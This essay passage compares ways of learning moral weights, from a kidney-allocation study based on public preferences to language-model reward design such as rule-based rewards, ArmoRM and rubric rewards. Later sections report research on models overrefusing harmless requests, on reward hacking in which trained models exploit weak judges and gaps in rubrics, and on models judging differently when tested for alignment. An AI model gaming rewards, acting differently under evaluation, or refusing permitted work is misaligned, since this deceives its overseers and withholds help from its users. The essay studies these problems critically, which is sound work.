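The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then picks, among the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. It therefore never reduces the number of transplants to favour a preferred patient. The researchers imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes, such as two patients with high scores against three with lower ones.

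The researchers tested the adapted program in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Both the standard and the adapted program matched about 62% of pairs. The standard program gave patients of all eight profiles about the same chance of a match, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. So a history of heavy drinking would barely change the chance of a transplant for a patient in an easily matched pair, but it could keep a patient with blood type O from getting one. The people who judged the profiles couldn't take this into account, because the profiles didn't mention blood type. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts for or against the method.

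They also replaced the learned scores with equally spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The simulation results hardly changed, so the learning contributed mainly a ranking of the eight profiles.

### Is leaving out race a top-down judgement?

Most respondents did not think race was an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out of the profiles. They note that the program might have learned to use race if the profiles had included it.

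Since the public made this judgement, the researchers can fairly deny that they imposed it. But they did impose the rule that people's general statements take priority over their choices between patients, and they set it before anyone chose. People may sincerely reject racial preference in general and still show it when they choose. The Andersons' ethicists work the other way round, since a verdict about a case can lead them to add a duty. Ross would have sympathized with Freedman and colleagues, because he had more trust in judgements about which considerations count than in judgements about what to do overall.

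Suppose 60 of the 100 respondents had wanted race to count. The researchers would have had to include it or overrule the respondents. I think they would more likely have overruled them, and that this would have been good, but it would have been a top-down judgement. If so, the actual exclusion of race rests on the researchers' own moral view, which the public happens to share.

The team excluded some considerations without having a moral objection to them. More people wanted dependents to count than not, but the team dropped this consideration because far fewer people had suggested it than any of the top three categories. The effect on a mother of three who loses a tie is the same whether the team excluded her children on principle or because too few people had mentioned dependents.

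### Correcting the public's judgements

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney study, defends this kind of method with Joshua August Skorburg in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (*Journal of Practical Ethics*). They begin with a transplant surgeon who told them about being woken at 3 a.m. to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He had only a few minutes, which left no time to read charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. They want a program that predicts what he would say if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

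Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg model their approach on the ideal observer of moral philosophy, someone informed, rational and impartial. Such a person should know which acts are wrong, if anybody does. They treat the observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. They think this lets them avoid choosing between moral theories, since they assume nothing about whether the observer would judge by consequences or by rules.

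The researchers would collect features from doctors and hospital administrators as well as the public. They would then remove duplicates, add features philosophers have proposed, and ask new participants whether they accept the edited list. This is more careful than counting mentions, but it gives the people who edit the list more influence. The researchers call the method a hybrid but say "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate, because people's categories guide the learning.

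Researchers would then correct people's answers for ignorance, an idea that goes back to Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. For kidneys, researchers could give participants different amounts of information and measure how their answers change. Some people may pass over a patient with skin cancer in remission because they overestimate the chance that it will return. If they choose differently once they know the prognosis, their first answer depended on that mistake.

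Researchers could detect confusion by showing three, six or nine features of each patient and checking whether the weights shift. They would reduce bias by hiding features such as race, then checking whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney, since other information such as a postcode can stand in for race. The authors admit they haven't tested all of these proposals.

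The correction for ignorance is the most convincing. It counts a change as an improvement only if the new information is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant, so it holds people to their own standards. Correcting for confusion is harder. If someone gives great weight to dependents only when she sees nine features, she may be overwhelmed, or dependents may matter more in combination with the other features. The paper acknowledges that these are difficult to tell apart. A researcher who assumes that weights should stay constant will treat the change in weight as an error and remove it, even if the second explanation is right.

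Impartiality is a moral requirement as well as a condition for thinking clearly. It suits a hospital dividing kidneys between strangers, but it would suit other moral questions less well, because Ross's duties of gratitude and fidelity are owed to particular people. Even in a kidney exchange, donors take part to save one particular person.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair once. Three of the system's designers, Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong, later helped test whether people's answers are stable enough that asking once is sufficient.

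In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies in which people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated in every session. The analysis included only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Stability was measured as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison, so it could not fall below 50%. In the second study, stability was close to or above 99% in the three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% in the three controversial ones. One of the controversial comparisons was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent and a patient who would gain 20 years and had none, though the two also differed in other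 ways. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated comparison the same way each time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency, since people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for learning weights, because close cases reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another. People answer more reliably when one patient is clearly favored, but almost any weights would fit those answers.

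The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People may be more consistent with themselves than these figures suggest, because the method itself causes some disagreement. When Boerstler and colleagues trained models on answers from an artificial judge who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed only 89% of the time. So about half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person might have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent.

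In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design on a larger scale, with eight features and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models of individual people had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

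Some people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most, while others kept using many features but changed the importance of each from session to session. Keswani and colleagues point out that the first pattern could reflect fatigue, which a designer should ignore, or a considered view taking shape, which she should respect. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and neither would more answers of the same kind, so someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later answers count.

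This probably does little damage to the 2020 system, because random wavering shrinks a majority but doesn't reverse it. Suppose that 60% of people favour one patient on reflection, and that everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. That patient still wins 57% of the choices (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), and the simulations suggest that only the order of the profiles matters much. A mistake that everyone tends to make in the same direction would be worse. So would applying the method to a single person, as the surgeon's program must, because there are no other people's answers to average with theirs.

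### Do people use fixed weights?

A learner can estimate weights even for someone who doesn't decide by weighing. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about which patient features should matter, and asked them to explain their choices in three comparisons.

Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or something similar. One counted whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that a child who loses a parent suffers enormously with or without siblings. Several thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others gave one feature more or less weight depending on another. Two said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough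 to make that likely. Four participants changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining themselves.

These habits cause trouble for any learner that works only from differences between patients. For the participant who didn't count children, having one child rather than none is decisive and having two rather than one is irrelevant, but the difference is 1 both times. A designer could fix this by scoring dependents as present or absent, but she would have to know about the threshold beforehand, and other participants would need a different scale.

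Freedman and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving each of the eight profiles its own score, which lets the three attributes interact in any way. But this method doesn't scale to many features. Eight features with five levels each would give 390,625 profiles, and nobody could judge enough pairs to score them all separately.

Most participants in the interviews thought that assigning priority weights described their approach well, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Their explanations may also be inaccurate, since people don't always know why they chose as they did. A weighted model could predict their choices well and still misrepresent their reasons. That matters more if a patient is entitled to an explanation than if the program only breaks ties. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights, and adding discussions to surveys so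 that people can explain and reconsider their answers.

The more recent *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that existing work on organ allocation confuses means with ends. It proposes asking people which long-run outcomes they prefer, instead of asking about individual patients, and then using an optimization program to work out the policy. This would deal with the surprise about blood types, because people could judge the overall pattern of who gets an organ. But somebody would still have to choose which outcomes to ask about, and the program would start from general goals and work down to individual cases, which makes the proposal more top-down than the kidney study.

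### What would make a majority's weights binding?

The strongest objection to learning from the public is that people's choices don't show what is right, even if everybody's answers are perfectly stable. A score of 0.236 measures only how often people would choose a certain patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that "no mere survey" can show which features really should influence who gets a kidney.

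The Andersons' systems have the same gap, but the Andersons fill it by assuming that the ethicists' agreed verdicts are correct. Freedman and colleagues can't assume every answer is correct, because their respondents contradict one another. They need a further premise to get from what most people choose to what the program ought to do.

One candidate is that the majority is more likely to be right than any individual. Freedman and colleagues mention research that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. This works if people's errors are independent and they are right more often than not. If they share a prejudice against drinkers, for example, a larger survey would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

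Another argument for using the public's weights is that the public has a right to decide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that the public pays for public hospitals, and that these hospitals may lose support if they ignore its values. These are good reasons to give people a say even where experts would judge better. But giving people a say requires a fair procedure, and the 289 online workers who answered for a dollar each were neither a representative sample nor the patients whose lives were at stake. The researchers acknowledge this, and present the study as a proof of concept that would need to include patients, donors and doctors before anyone used it.

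The two premises can also conflict. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method "artificial improved democracy" because it corrects public opinion for ignorance, confusion and bias. If the majority has authority because it has a right to decide, correction is a problem, because the corrected vote is no longer the one people cast. If the majority has authority because it is likely to be right, correction makes sense, but a small group of well-informed judges might do even better.

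The designer's choice of judges matters. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Krütli and others in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. Medical experts know more about the prognosis for skin cancer, but Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much a patient's children should matter. Ethicists might claim to judge that better, but their intuitions seem no less prone to bias than other people's. It would be sensible to rely on doctors for the facts and give the public a large say in the priorities, with discussion before the vote. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public deliberate and try to agree. That would improve the procedure, but its result would still need one of the two premises.

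### The five questions asked of the kidney system

The public proposed the considerations, whereas MedEthEx took its considerations from a book on biomedical ethics. Asking the public made the list less arbitrary, but the researchers then reduced it to three considerations, and public input didn't make that cutoff any less arbitrary.

The researchers guessed which value of each attribute people would prefer, but they did not build these guesses into the model, which would have fitted the opposite preferences equally well. It could even have learned that past cancer counts against a young patient and in favour of an old one, which GenEth could not do without a new feature.

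The researchers chose the two values that each attribute could take. A 50-year-old who has two drinks a day fits none of the eight profiles, so anyone using the program for real patients would have to either add values and collect new judgements or decide which profile is closest.

The verdicts came from the 289 participants, and each answer counted equally. No ethicist checked them, and the model cannot mark a majority's choice as a mistake.

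People judged all 28 pairs of profiles, so no pair depends on extrapolation. But the program chooses between groups of patients, which nobody judged, and it does so by adding up their scores, a rule the researchers chose. Suppose it must save either two young, rarely drinking patients with past cancer, or one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile. With the learned scores, it saves the mixed pair, whose total is 1.003 against 0.472. With the equally spaced scores, it saves the two patients with past cancer, whose total is 1.998 against 1.993. Both sets of scores agree with the public's ranking of individuals, so that ranking doesn't settle which group to save.

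## Fixed criteria and fitted weights in language-model training

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often divide the work much as the Andersons did. They write criteria for a good answer, use a second language model to score each answer on those criteria, and either set each criterion's weight by hand or fit the weights to data.

The resemblance to weighing duties is structural. Many of the criteria have nothing to do with morality, and the two designs from 2024 described below were developed without reference to Ross. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) do draw the comparison in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They call helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers commonly want in a model, prima facie duties, close to Ross's beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence. The match is loose, since Ross's beneficence extends to everyone, while a chatbot's helpfulness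 mostly concerns the person asking. But like Ross's list, the three ideals don't settle what to do when they conflict, as when an honest answer would cause harm.

A reward model is a program that scores each answer for quality. It is usually trained on pairs of answers in which somebody marked the better one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

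### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They wrote 21 propositions that can be true or false of an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology." A grader, another language model, estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true. Further features give the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.

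The total reward for answer *c* to prompt *p* is

total(p, c) = helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

Here "helpful" is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature, and each w is a fitted weight.

Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the request. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is a flaw in a refusal to write malware but is required in a reply to someone contemplating suicide. Holists about reasons would expect such reversals, but here the developers specified them in a table.

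To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written answers each, typically one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The fitting procedure minimizes the average of

max(0, 1 + total(p, worse) − total(p, better))

over pairs of answers to the same prompt. This is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a refusal that lectures the user and 1.5 to a polite one. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. A weight of −1.5 on the proposition "judgmental" lowers the lecture to 0.5, and the loss disappears.

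The developers' own rules determined which answer in a pair ranked higher, without judgments from ethicists or the public. The priorities were therefore in place before the fitting began, and the fitting only determined how large the bonuses and penalties had to be for the total reward to match them. In MedEthEx, by contrast, the priorities came from judged cases. People did label 518 answers, but this was to improve the grader's instructions, and they judged only whether propositions were true.

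Members of the research team compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness, although the model trained on human rankings was safer. An earlier version of that model had refused every harmless request in the test. Its training data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The developers had to add bad refusals to the data by hand.

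Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand, giving the five classes 1, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓ and −1, or ten times those values. The resulting models generally refused more harmless requests than the model with fitted weights, but they were sometimes safer. Fitting therefore affected the balance between caution and usefulness, even though the developers had already decided which answers were better.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

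No set of constant weights could fit MedEthEx's four verdicts on the scale its designers chose. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also thought constant weights too rigid for language models, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but matters little when someone wants help with mathematics.

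Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. It learned these from eight datasets in which people or language models had rated answers. A second, smaller network, the gating network, reads the prompt and chooses the weights. The score for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

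where each r is an adjusted rating, and the weights g are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on ten datasets of paired answers, roughly a million pairs in all, using the Bradley-Terry model that the kidney researchers also used.

The adjustment to the ratings was the designers' decision. Most of the ratings rose with the length of an answer, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each. They chose the multiple to remove the correlation in a reference dataset. In effect, they overruled their raters because they thought length should not count in an answer's favour.

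Suppose a nursing student and a person who has just mentioned wanting to die both ask for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Answer A states the dose, and answer B tells the person asking to follow the packet and ask a pharmacist. The ratings in the table are invented and cover only two objectives, helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1 for the student, while the weights for the person at risk are 0.4 and 0.6.

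| | Helpfulness | Safety | Score for the student | Score for the person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The ranking of the answers reverses although their ratings stay the same. Answer A ranks higher whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, so no single pair of weights could produce both rankings.

But context can also affect the ratings, since ArmoRM rates an answer together with its prompt. If answer A's safety rating fell to 0 for the person at risk, then even with constant weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the student would still get answer A, by 0.75 to 0.65, and the person at risk would get answer B, by 0.65 to 0.63. Whether constant weights fail depends on how someone scored the options, as with MedEthEx's autonomy scale.

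ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two answers. The single-score model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with about 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with the same 19 objectives and constant weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the weights vary.

With ArmoRM, people can no longer read the rule that sets the weights. A developer can print the 19 weights and ratings for one prompt, and might find that an answer won mainly on style. But she has to run the gating network to know the weights for the next prompt, and that network has about 6.3 million connection weights, calculated from its published dimensions. Several objectives are also overall quality scores, and a large weight on one of these explains very little.

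*reward-lens* (2026) examined where in the network a preference between two answers forms. In a single-score reward model, the preference consistently formed about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average and the location varied much more from pair to pair, which *reward-lens* attributes to ArmoRM's multiple objectives. Understanding how ArmoRM reached one verdict might therefore help little in understanding the next.

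The weights can be zero but not negative, so apart from the correction for length, a higher rating on an objective can never count against an answer. Two of the objectives measure complexity, so if complexity makes an answer to a simple question worse, the gating network can give complexity zero weight but can't penalize it.

### A rubric for every question

More recent work replaces the fixed list of criteria with a separate list for each prompt, called a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check, and to supplement automatic checks where they exist.

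Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI's models write the rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. The model that writes a rubric labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

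(w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3.

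Suppose one answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data, notes that such severe acidosis calls for caution, and then recommends all 780 units. It meets one essential, one important and one optional criterion, for 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. Another answer gives only "about 150 units over four hours". It meets the other essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, for 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36, so the dangerous answer gets the higher reward. Gunjal and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, but it follows from their published rubric and weights. A rule with minimums, like MedEthEx's clauses, could make the safe dose a condition of any reward.

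The method still worked better than asking a judge for a score without a rubric. It improved scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The version that let the judge weigh the criteria did best overall. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics would have an advantage.

The weights made little difference. Models trained with the importance labels scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset, and those trained without them scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their relative weight, whereas the Andersons' whole problem was how to determine relative weight.

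### Answers that satisfy the rubric and miss its purpose

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens with rubrics.

In one kind of failure, the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak judge and checked its marks against those of three stronger models. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. For example, a criterion might ask for a dose and a reason for it, and the judge might accept the dose alone.

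In the other case, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge, models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

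Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of criteria in their rubrics explains this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. They acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. The preferences also come from language models rather than doctors, though the three judges agreed on the direction of every change.

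Others have looked for remedies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study when models start to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Only this last approach could add a consideration the rubric had missed.

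The Andersons' systems avoid this problem because nothing in them learns to score well under the decision principle. The closest parallel to the problem is a person who describes a promise as minor because she would rather not keep it. Training a language model can have a similar effect without that motive, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score.

### How language models weigh conflicting duties

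Ashkinaze and colleagues tested what nine language models learn from examples of a person's choices. In one set of examples, the person always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the person would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The values tested included six of Ross's duties, all but gratitude.

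On average, the models followed the value in 30% of cases and the surface feature in the rest. When told to follow the value, they did so more often, but still less than half the time. Both predictions fit the examples equally well, so the result measures the models' bias. MedEthEx could not have made this mistake, because its designers gave it duties and no information about style. The models learned from examples in their prompts, without further training, so the result may not apply to models trained on millions of preferences.

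Developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave, and the principles within a specification can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It found contradictions between written principles, and different priorities in different families of models. The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict, the people and algorithms that rank answers must choose between the principles, and have substantial discretion in doing so.

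Some priorities may result from training without anyone choosing them. *TenetBench* (2026) tests models, in Russian, on requests that can conflict with professional codes of ethics. The models fulfilled requests involving confidentiality without breaching the code in 43.5% of answers, compared with 9.6% for other duties. They did worst on following procedures and on conflicts of interest. *TenetBench* suggests that this is because general safety training covers privacy but not duties specific to a profession. The weaker models didn't recognize that leaving out a required disclosure was a breach, so the poor results aren't necessarily a failure of weighing.

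*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) estimates weights directly. Each of 20 models took the role of a country's leader and decided whether to start a war in 32 situations, which combined high and low values of five considerations, such as civilian victims and the probability of success. If models judge differently when tested for alignment, as the title reports, the weights measured in a test may not be the ones they use elsewhere.

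*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains models on dilemmas between two duties taken from classical books. A language model translates each dilemma into logic, and a program checks that either duty can be fulfilled but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The translation may leave out a compromise that the story allows, and the check would not detect the omission. According to the paper's subtitle, training models on arguments that they reward themselves makes the models "decisive but pliable". A model that readily picks a side but also readily changes it has not learned a stable priority between duties.

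### Which objections return

The objection about arbitrariness applies in full to the choice of policies. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on the policies, and treat their design as outside the scope of the paper. This is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it means that the method can't be used to justify the policies to anyone who rejects them.

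Breaking a vague standard into small propositions reduces vagueness without removing it. OpenAI's largest grader was 98% accurate on whether an answer contained a statement of inability to comply, but 83% accurate on whether an answer fully complied with the request.

The objection about fallible judges now applies to language models as well as people. The models write the rubrics, apply them and often check the results, so they may share mistakes that comparing one model with another would not reveal. The objection that preferences don't establish what is right also applies to ArmoRM, whose gating network learned only which answers raters had preferred.

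Rigidity is less of a problem because developers can change a proposition and refit its weights on a laptop in minutes, though they then have to retrain the language model. Giving each question its own rubric also partly addresses the worry that no single list of considerations could cover every case. The Andersons would have a machine abstain, but Mu and colleagues count needless refusals as errors and measure how often they happen.

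### The five questions asked of reward design

OpenAI's developers chose the considerations for rule-based rewards. The builders of eight datasets chose the considerations for ArmoRM, so helpfulness appears twice, rated by different judges to different standards. Language models, guided by reference answers, chose most of the considerations in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Mu and colleagues decide separately for each kind of request whether a proposition counts for or against an answer. ArmoRM's weights can't be negative, so its objectives always count in an answer's favour. In a rubric, the wording of a criterion determines which way it counts.

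The scales are simple. A grader gives a probability, and ArmoRM's designers convert every rating to a number between 0 and 1. A rubric's criterion is either met or not, so a slightly wrong dose counts the same as a fatal one.

The verdicts used to fit OpenAI's weights came from its developers' rules, and those used to fit ArmoRM's came from people and language models. *Rubrics as Rewards* fits no weights to verdicts; either the researchers set the weights, or the judge weighs the criteria without preset weights.

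During training, the fitted formula or the judge scores answers that nobody ranked. After training, none of these rules determines what the language model does. Its answer to a new question depends on what it learned from earlier rewards, and it may have learned the purpose of the criteria or only a way to satisfy them.
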